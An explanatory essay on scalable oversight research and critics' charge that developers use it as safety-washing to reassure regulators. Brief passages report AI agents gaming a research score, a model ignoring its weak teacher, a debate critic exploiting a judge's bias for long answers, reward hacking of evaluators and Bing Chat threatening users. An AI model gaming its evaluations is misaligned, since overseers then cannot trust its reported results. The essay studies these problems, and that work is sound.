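# Scalable oversight research as reassurance to regulators, and the charge of safety-washing

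## What oversight research is, and what safety-washing means

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work people cannot reliably judge unaided, such as a very large body of computer code or a long chain of technical reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all publish this research, and developers also describe it to lawmakers and regulators. Some critics call this safety-washing, meaning that it makes the work seem to improve AI safety more than it does. Developers answer that the research is real and that detailed rules should wait for it or follow it. A third group argues that published results make binding rules easier to write.

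A standard method for training AI models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once they cannot, training may reward answers that only look good, and the model may exploit its evaluator's blind spots, which researchers call reward hacking. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its content becomes too difficult for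 experts to understand, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

### Four methods

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win arguments over a question, with a human judge deciding which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and that a judge can therefore recognise a flaw they would never have found alone once an opponent points it out.

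AI critique is a simpler method in which a model lists the faults in a piece of work and a person decides how to use the list. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people with this kind of help found about 50% more flaws in written answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), trained models to critique code. Evaluators preferred the models' comments to human ones in 63% of cases, though the models also reported bugs that did not exist.

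*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of that name, which relies on AI feedback guided by written principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers against a short list of principles and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a model instead of a person picks the less harmful of two answers, and its choices supply the reward for further training. People write the principles, about ten in the original experiments, but do not label which outputs are harmful.

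Weak-to-strong generalization means training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measuring how far it exceeds that supervisor. Unlike debate and critique, which are meant to improve the supervision, this approach leaves the supervision poor in the hope that a capable model will do well despite it.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

For policy purposes, a demonstration is a published result showing that a method works under stated experimental conditions. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper of December 2023 is a clear example, though its models, from the GPT-4 family, are now several generations old.

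Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so Burns and colleagues built an analogy. A small model took the place of the human supervisor and a large model took the place of the future system. For each task they then went through three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy. This weak supervisor then labelled fresh examples, getting some of them wrong.
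2. They fine-tuned the large model on those flawed labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned the large model separately on correct answers, to see the best it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

The score compares the three results:

performance gap recovered = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 81%. The student has gained 21 of a possible 30 points, so its score is 0.7. The score would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor and 1 if it matched the ceiling.

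Listeners can easily miss two limits of this ratio when someone quotes it in a hearing. First, it doesn't show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A supervisor at 60%, a ceiling at 62% and a student at 61.4% also give 0.7. Second, measuring the ceiling requires correct answers, so researchers can compute the ratio only on tasks where somebody already knows them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no such answers will exist for the tasks that motivate the research.

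The argument is that a student might outperform its teacher because a large model has already acquired the relevant abilities from pretraining, its initial training on a vast body of text. The teacher's labels then only need to indicate which ability the task requires, and imperfect labels may be enough for that.

The results supported this more on some tasks than on others. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were poorest on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, where the share was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. This task is the closest of the three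 to the practical problem, because companies use a reward model in place of human judgment when they train a chatbot.

Burns and colleagues also tried to raise the scores. One method added a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions by the student, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median score on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Passing labels upward through models of intermediate size helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

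Burns and colleagues acknowledged that no method worked in every setting, and offered theirs as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today". They also gave two reasons why the analogy may make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had some difficulty imitating the mistakes of small ones. The large models had also probably seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining, but a superhuman model will not have seen superhuman answers, so its abilities may be harder to draw out.

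OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, opened by stating that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". Later in the same short text, it added that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data. A reader who stops before that limitation is likely to be much more reassured than one who reaches it.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

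Later researchers kept the three steps and the score, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does, and put much of their effort into finding out when the effect appears. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models are closer in size, which is a problem for a method eventually meant to bridge a wide gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective, and warns against training the student too long on weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the effect depends on pretraining. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model provides no labels but criticises the strong model's answers, which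 the strong model then revises. This improved results on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI do the research. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the score for a pair of small open models on a dataset of chat preferences. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

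Then Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect a fault in how they ran that single trial, and they may be right, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. Some agents gamed the score. One ignored the weak teacher after finding that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. A method can therefore score 0.97 and still be far from usable in training, even within one company and one project.

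Recent evidence also supports debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI did not improve it. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but most settings showed no comparable gain. The mixed results matter because human judges are slow and expensive, so a company that wanted to use debate at scale would be tempted to automate the judging.

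*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the reward. Without debate, the model soon learned to fool the judge. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the gain of about two percentage points closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the critic's length because, in early runs, an uncapped critic won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

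### Agenda, demonstration, deployment, outside check

Policy discussions tend not to distinguish between four things called safety research. The first is a research agenda, which sets out what someone hopes to find and how. The 2018 debate paper was largely an agenda, since it reported one small image experiment and left the rest of the testing to later work. The second is a demonstration, which shows that a method works under stated conditions. The third is deployment, the routine use of a method in training, testing or monitoring the models a company runs or sells. The fourth is a deployed method that outsiders have checked, with enough access to find out whether it does what the company believes it does.

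OpenAI's work on AI critique shows that a successful demonstration can still be far from ready for deployment. McAleese and colleagues successfully demonstrated a code critic, CriticGPT, in 2024. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) reports that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". It describes a successor that can search the whole codebase and run programs, and that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. These figures come from the team that built the reviewer. They show that it is used and give some evidence that it is useful, but they don't replace an outside check.

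Careful people can disagree even about whether such a tool counts as scalable oversight. Trębacz, in a talk of the same title, presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. Bodkin and colleagues, writing almost a year later, state that no documented case exists of frontier companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. They define the term as overseeing systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs, and they cite debate experiments as progress in the field. Under the broader definition, which covers any work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, a tool for reviewing more code than humans can read does qualify.

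There is stronger evidence that Constitutional AI is in use. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its latest set of principles directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. That report doesn't establish whether the method would work on a model much more capable than its supervisor, and Bai and colleagues made their own hopes for it conditional on the supervisor's abilities growing in proportion.

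Outside checks also vary in depth. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposed scale of four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. From the second level upwards, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how safety processes work in practice. Sharing a summary with a friendly reviewer provides some outside checking, but far less than these audits would.

What a method does is separate from who can compel a company to use it. Self-governance means safety rules that a company writes, applies and can change by itself, including voluntary commitments to governments. A binding requirement is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a regulator's power to stop an activity. Under self-governance, a company may deploy an excellent method and abandon it a year later. Research may also have a political effect, called policy reassurance here, when it makes officials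 less convinced that they need to act, whether or not anyone intended this. Even an entirely accurate paper can have this effect if a legislator mistakes a demonstration for a deployed method.

### Safety-washing

The term is related to the older "greenwashing", environmentalists' word for companies making themselves look cleaner than they are. In the late 2010s, critics of the technology industry adapted it into "ethics washing", meaning professing concern for ethical AI while changing little. "Safety-washing" followed. One reader of AI forums recalled hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018, but it spread among people worried about catastrophic risk after Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

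Scholl's opening example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl says Chevron spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them, but grants that greenwashing often does some environmental good. Similarly, a research finding can be sound and still help a company look safer than it is. Scholl's example from AI was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the safest path to general intelligence.

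The usage soon widened, and by early 2023 forum writers were applying the word to companies that publicise a safety team but give it little power. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it more narrowly, for general capability gains passed off as progress on safety. Some objected early on that, while a factory's emissions can be measured, there is no agreed measure of whether a company is approaching AI safety correctly, so the word can become a way to attack people whose research one dislikes. This objection has force against loose uses of the term, but less against a charge that compares a particular claim with the published result.

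Such charges cover at least three kinds of conduct. Suppose that a company's representative describes the weak-to-strong paper to a legislative committee. Saying that the company already relies on the method to control its models, while knowing this to be false, would be deliberate deception. Proving it would take evidence of what the representative knew, such as internal documents. Citing the 80% on language tasks but omitting the 10% on reward modelling would be selective framing, which misleads the committee with true statements. Anyone who has the paper can detect it. The third kind is sincere overstatement, in which the representative believes, without any bad faith, that the method will carry over to superhuman systems and says so with more confidence than the experiments allow. Detecting it requires comparing that confidence with the evidence.

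Some forum writers think safety-washing is usually sincere overstatement. In their view, a company's commercial and reputational interests bias its researchers' judgment without anyone deciding to mislead. Such motives are very hard to establish from outside, which is a good reason to use the term for the gap between claims and results, and to treat intent to mislead as a separate accusation that needs its own proof.

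## The critics' case: research that takes the place of rules

The critics' charge concerns what safety research does in politics. On their account, work on supervising advanced AI reassures officials, who then see less need for law, and without law companies have little reason to use whatever the research produces. Few critics argue the whole of this from beginning to end. Some write about the way companies describe their methods, others about lobbying or about the research itself. Put together, their case comes to four premises:

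1. Developers present oversight research to officials as a sign that the risks of advanced AI are in hand.
2. Officials cannot easily tell a promising result from a working safeguard.
3. The resulting impression lowers the need that officials see for binding law.
4. Without binding law, companies leave costly safety methods unused.

If all four are true, oversight research helps to keep itself out of use, however good it is and whatever its authors intended.

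The argument holds only if all four premises are true, though. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A critic who has documented one premise well still has to support the other three.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 would be false if developers left oversight research out of their letters and testimony, or cited it to show how much remains unsolved. There is already some reason to doubt the premise. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People trying to persuade officials that everything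 was under control would be unlikely to sign such a request. But signing commits a person to little, and a company's written comments on a particular bill are better evidence.

Premise 2 fails if officials have good independent advice, and they do have some. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review prepared for governments, described growing risks in its 2026 edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an article about the report's chair, summed up the situation by saying that safeguards aren't keeping up. An official who has read that is less likely to mistake one good result for a solution. But a review of published work can't make up for what companies don't publish. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the frontier of AI development is invisible to everyone outside the companies, and that one of them could lose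 control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

Premise 3 concerns whether the research changed officials' minds. Officials might hear of promising research and still want a law just as much, or want it more because they now believe companies could comply. They might also have decided against legislation for other reasons, such as fear of driving an industry abroad. In that case the research may have comforted them, but it did not change their decision.

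Companies would refute premise 4 by adopting expensive methods without being legally required to. OpenAI's use of its automated code reviewer is a weak counterexample, because a tool that catches bugs pays for itself. Adopting a method that delays a release or makes a model less useful would be stronger evidence. Benton says companies neglect such methods because they would lose too much by falling behind competitors. Benton adds that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face antitrust liability, so even those that want restraint may need a change in the law.

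Premise 4 could be true even if the others were false. Competition would keep companies from using costly methods even if no official had heard of oversight research. Evidence that companies neglect these methods therefore supports the case for law, but it doesn't show that research has taken law's place. To show that, the critics need premise 3, for which they have offered the least support.

### "Ethical AI" as a precedent

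The argument predates the current concern with superhuman systems. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former AI researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made it about "ethical AI" in a 2019 essay for The Intercept. In a passage quoted by The Mac Observer, Ochigame argued that MIT lent credibility to the idea that large technology companies could police their own use of AI, as calls for regulation grew. The companies steered discussion towards voluntary principles, "responsible practices" and technical adjustments.

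During 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans on facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder legislation requiring technical adjustments such as tests for bias. These tests can establish whether the software works equally well on different faces, but not whether the police should be scanning faces at all.

Kalbag's *How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation* quotes Ochigame as writing that some of the field's research is useful and nuanced, but that most of the well-funded work fits the industry's preference for adjusting controversial technologies over restricting them by law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned more bluntly that technology firms were funding academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action and delay real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech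 funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

Both critiques accuse the companies of acting deliberately. But the research's fit with industry preferences and the source of its funding don't show that legislators held back because of the research, and four cities passed bans while "ethical AI" was flourishing.

Ochigame's account improves premise 3 in one respect. It holds that technology companies like voluntary practices best, but that their second choice is a law requiring technical changes that don't cut much into profits. Large firms may prefer such a law to none, since they can afford the staff to comply with it. Reassurance might therefore produce a weak law instead of no law. This is plausible, but it makes the premise harder to test. The passage of a bill no longer counts against the critics unless somebody can say how strong the bill would have been without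 the reassurance.

### Avoiding the law and changing it

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply the argument to AI safety, technique by technique. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between two ways of reducing the burden of a law. A mechanism of avoidance leaves the law unchanged but weakens its effect, either by making detection less likely or by reaching the same result through conduct that the law treats more lightly. Wu's example was peer-to-peer file sharing through networks such as Napster and KaZaA, which copyright law struggled to reach. A mechanism of change seeks to change the law itself, to secure a lighter penalty or a more favourable rule. Wu was thinking mainly of lobbying, and Yew and Judge add that a technology can do the same job.

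One of the critics' examples of avoidance is a 2018 agreement between Google and Mastercard to compare encrypted records, which let Google learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. If so, rules written for identifiable data might not apply, even though Google still got the information it wanted.

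Yew and Judge compare the way companies can influence regulation to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled fire to fight a wildfire. A company that already has its own tests, thresholds and safety policy gives officials something to endorse, which can narrow the rules they would otherwise have written.

The critics ask how companies present each technique (its frame) and how it affects a company's position under present or future law (its function). Framing requires only selection, not a hidden motive or exaggeration. A company can say truthfully that encryption protects privacy and leave out the rules it hopes to escape.

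| Technique | Frame | Function, according to Yew and Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Privacy, security | Moves data outside rules on identifiable personal information |
| Open-source release | Innovation, shared research | Helps to win exemptions |
| Evaluations | Scientific rigour | Supports voluntary commitments and makes companies the technical authority |
| Alignment techniques | Automatic supervision | Hides human labour and blurs liability |

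Open-source release has the clearest legal result. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that the EU's AI Act should exclude open-source software because of its importance to innovation. The final Act exempts it, with exceptions that include high-risk systems. Even here, Yew and Judge document only a request and a matching outcome, and lawmakers might have written the exemption anyway.

### A science both rigorous and immature

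Yew and Judge's most interesting argument concerns evaluations, the tests that companies use to find out what a model can do. Company safety frameworks depend on these tests because the frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which a company agrees to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. The commitments are only as dependable as the tests, which companies describe favorably. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that evaluations give "strong evidence" of a model's abilities, and OpenAI called its evaluations "science-backed" in its 2025 framework.

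Companies describe the same science as young when they discuss legislation. OpenAI did so in 2023 in response to a request for comment, and Amodei did so in 2024 about a California bill. They conclude from this that detailed law would be premature and that governments should help the science mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in which the immaturity of testing justifies more research, the research makes testing look more rigorous, and that appearance makes voluntary commitments seem sufficient.

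The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. A test may give good evidence that a model can do something dangerous but poor evidence that it can't. The tests may also have improved between 2023 and 2024, when the remarks about immaturity were made, and 2025, when the remarks about rigour were made. But if the science had matured enough by 2025 to support the company's own policy, its immaturity had become a weaker reason to delay legislation.

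Yew and Judge also doubt that outside institutions break the loop. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but it often publishes neither its results nor whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge compare such arrangements to Wall Street's credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. The comparison is loose for a government institute, but it fits better where an evaluator depends on a company for access to its models, a dependence that some forum critics strongly emphasize. These critics also object that outside testing leaves the public to prove a model dangerous, when they think the company should have to prove it safe.

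### Constitutional AI at the European Parliament

Yew and Judge's paper comes closest to scalable oversight in its discussion of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They observe that companies advertise how little human work the newer techniques need. OpenAI promotes a method called rule-based rewards partly because it avoids "recurrent human input", and in Constitutional AI one model supervises another. Yew and Judge call this a "human-out-of-the-loop" paradigm. They expect it to draw attention away from the workers who label data and test models, and to make checking an AI system seem like a technical matter that needs no outside scrutiny. It may also blur liability by leaving only an automated process to blame for outputs that a person would once have approved.

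The label is a little unfair to Constitutional AI, since people still write the principles. Whether automation blurs liability depends on the law. A rule that made a company liable for its model's actions, regardless of who or what had checked them, would leave little confusion.

The critics' example of the effect on officials comes from the European Parliament. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that its model Claude would power a chatbot for searching the Parliament's archives, which hold over two million documents going back to 1952 (Euronews, 2024). The archivists wanted to make this material easier to search and open to anyone who needed it, according to Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*.

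The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, later examined how the archive unit had justified its choice in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). In documents quoted there, the unit wrote that Claude's constitutional approach "ensures" that answers respect the values of the UN's human rights declaration, and referred to the training data's "compliance" with the approach.

In this case officials did mistake a training method for a guarantee, since training on written principles can't ensure that every answer follows them. The example is good evidence for premise 2 but not for premise 3, because the officials were archivists choosing a search tool. Yew and Judge attribute the language of compliance to "the EU Parliament", which makes it sound like the view of legislators. ICCL itself points out that members of the same Parliament had been at the forefront of proposing rules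 for generative AI in the AI Act. Anthropic's description of its method may have helped the company win a customer, but it did not keep the Parliament from legislating.

Yew and Judge accept that encryption or alignment may protect people while also improving a company's legal position. They do not argue that the techniques fail, so a developer can't answer them by showing that a method works. They show what these techniques can do for a company, but finding out how often officials have dropped or softened a rule because of the techniques would require evidence about particular laws.

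### Demands for more evidence

Officials may wait to act because they feel reassured or because they believe they don't know enough. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have long encouraged the belief that officials don't know enough to act.

Casper and colleagues draw their history partly from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industry interests promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and then argued that the science was too unsettled to justify rules. To show the similarity with AI, Casper and colleagues print three quotations without their sources and invite readers to guess who was speaking. The sources, which are hard to tell apart, are a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965,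 Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill in California. They also quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped to run its campaign and later turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The likeness to these earlier cases proves less than it seems to, because people who ask for evidence sound much the same whether they are stalling or have a point, and the cases are all ones in which waiting turned out to be a mistake. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp. The AI companies also differ from the tobacco industry, which played down the danger of its product. Benton notes that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing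 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If oversight research causes delay, it does so by suggesting that people will learn to manage a danger the companies admit.

Casper and colleagues' argument about the sources of evidence applies more directly to oversight research. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on how it arose. An official who judges the state of safety from published papers is likely to see more of the successes than of the failures. Casper and colleagues also found that a well-known 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors.

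Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as duties to register large models, report incidents or commission an independent risk assessment, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. Some people worry that these rules would lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

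That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the science is too young for any law, but a weaker one to a developer who accepts reporting duties and objects only to detailed technical requirements.

### Whether oversight benchmarks measure safety

Critics also question the research itself. If results counted as safety progress merely reflect more capable models, officials are taking reassurance from something that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues tested this possibility in 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

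They first scored 26 chat models for general ability. They converted the models' results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics to a common scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other.

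Researchers commonly use two of the tests in scalable oversight experiments. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation with general ability was 77.7%. On QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text, it was 88.8%. The ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so by this measure the oversight tests were ability tests too. Some safety tests gave very different results. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models generally did worse.

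Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods tend to be general capability work under another name, and that oversight benchmarks are "highly liable to be used for safetywashing". The first conclusion goes further than their figures support. Researchers typically run oversight experiments on a test such as QuALITY. They can keep the models fixed and measure whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer more often after reading a debate or a critique. Stronger models score higher on the same questions, but that doesn't settle whether the help works. Oversight tests deserve the allowance that Ren and colleagues make for the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They accept that the score may be informative when researchers compare methods on one model, and object to its use for comparing different models.

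Their figures do weaken a developer's claim that a new model's higher GPQA score shows progress in oversight. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had done something similar with a bias benchmark. The company reported one part of the benchmark as a safety measure, although that part mostly tracks ability, with a correlation of 76.8%, and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

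Some later experiments have measured more of what Ren and colleagues found missing. The debate study by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, examined supervision by tracking how long the AI judge stayed reliable. But the easiest figure to quote from it is the gain in accuracy on mathematics problems, and an official who heard only that figure could not tell whether supervision had improved or a model had just become better at mathematics.

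### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to quit the companies that build the most advanced models. He argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He adds that safety research has lost priority and that no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely.

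These are reasons to doubt how much safety staff can achieve from within. The claim that published safety research lulls officials is a separate one, and it is hard to reconcile with one of Bengio's remarks. He doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time "even while the companies ask for it". He had already said in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. If that is how the companies' position comes across, their research is not reassuring many people, though most diplomats, unlike Bengio, can't judge the papers for themselves.

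The reassurance Bengio describes affects researchers. He recalls telling himself for years that catastrophic risks, if they were real, were remote and that others would find fixes in time. Encouraging oversight papers could strengthen that belief in a company as easily as in a ministry. Bengio also has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that groups like it need people like them.

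People on forums have argued for years about whether to take safety jobs at AI companies. Defenders say that insiders can see what their employers are doing, keep the colleagues who build the models in contact with people who worry about them, and blow the whistle if necessary. Sceptics answer that this last benefit depends on someone actually blowing the whistle. Benton left Anthropic for METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems from outside, hoping that showing independent checks are possible would change the companies' incentives.

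### Replies to the critics

The early objection to the word safety-washing was that people can pin it on any research they dislike, and a similar objection applies to Yew and Judge's scheme. They find an anti-regulatory function in encryption, synthetic data, open release, testing and alignment, and it's hard to think of a protective technology that would be exempt. Critics can accuse a company of arguing for delay if it says its methods are unfinished, or of arguing that law is unnecessary if it says they work. If the company supports a bill, critics can cite Ochigame's point that large firms like mild regulation. Since critics can make the accusation whatever a company does, it gives no information about any particular company.

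Critics can avoid this problem by stating in advance what would count in a company's favour. One forum writer has tried to do so by ranking actions by how hard they would be to explain if the company were not acting in good faith. The list includes backing a binding law that the company had opposed and that goes against its commercial interests, and giving up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish. Essays and promises to do better rank too low to count.

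A more serious difficulty is that the critics' evidence consists mostly of statements, which don't show that the research reassured officials. To show that, they would need to know what officials believed before and after they heard about the research, and whether any of them changed a bill as a result. Researchers could give two groups of legislative staff the same briefing, but include a promising oversight result for only one group, and then ask both how urgently they thought legislation was needed. Failing that, successive drafts of a bill and the reasons officials gave at the time would help. Neither Yew and Judge nor Casper and colleagues report such a comparison. They could fairly answer that companies hold much of the relevant information. That is a reason to demand disclosure, but the mechanism remains plausible rather than observed.

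One researcher with experience at an AI company doubts that anyone would choose this kind of work for publicity, because research on extreme risks strikes most outsiders as odd and a company could gain more goodwill for less money in other ways. The researcher thinks people who work on more ordinary harms, or on sharing the benefits of AI, have more reason to worry that their employer is using them for publicity. Another forum member replied that people concerned about extreme risks have some influence and include researchers the companies want to hire, so companies benefit from appearing to share their concern.

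The researcher's point is about motive, but research that a company funds sincerely can still reassure an official. The point also seems truer of the general public than of governments. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own. An official who has just heard the companies themselves describe a loss of control over AI agents would no longer find a paper on supervising superhuman systems odd, and a cheaper gesture would probably not reassure that official as much.

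## The developers' case: learn first, then write flexible rules

Developers who resist detailed rules argue that nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, so a legislature that writes one into law now will probably choose badly. They seldom claim to have made advanced AI safe. Their nascency argument is that the science of AI safety is too young for prescriptive law. This doesn't rule out other kinds of law, and Anthropic has asked for several of them while making the nascency argument at length.

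### Why a law should not name a method

Developers fear that early rules would lock them into outdated methods, and the history of AI critique illustrates this. If a legislature impressed by CriticGPT had required every large developer in the summer of 2024 to use a critic of that design, OpenAI, which later replaced the design, would have had to keep using the inferior tool until legislators amended the law.

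Companies' own safety rules change quickly too. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its safety framework in September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning or that it is loosening rules it now finds inconvenient, and only someone who reads each change can tell which.

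Developers also say that the research needs the most advanced models and the people who build them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as debate and Constitutional AI need large models. The automated weak-to-strong project lends this some support, since a method that did very well on small open models produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, though in only one trial. This reasoning implies that researchers need access to frontier models. But companies could give outsiders that access, or a law could require them to, so it doesn't favour leaving the rules to companies.

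Developers argue that publication spreads good practice without a law, because rivals can adopt whatever works. The best evidence for this concerns safety frameworks rather than oversight methods. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the third version of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

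Developers conclude that a law should set the outcomes companies must achieve and the facts they must disclose, but let companies choose their techniques.

### What the companies told Washington in 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, asked how the government should hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) lists unsettled questions: how to choose auditors with the right expertise and incentives, what standards to hold a model to, and how to allow for systems that change after an assessment. OpenAI nevertheless supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A licence could require a developer to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards, much as licences do in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing.

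OpenAI's comment doesn't mention debate, AI critique or any other scalable oversight method. The critics' first premise fails here because OpenAI neither offered oversight research as reassurance nor treated open scientific questions as a reason to avoid binding law.

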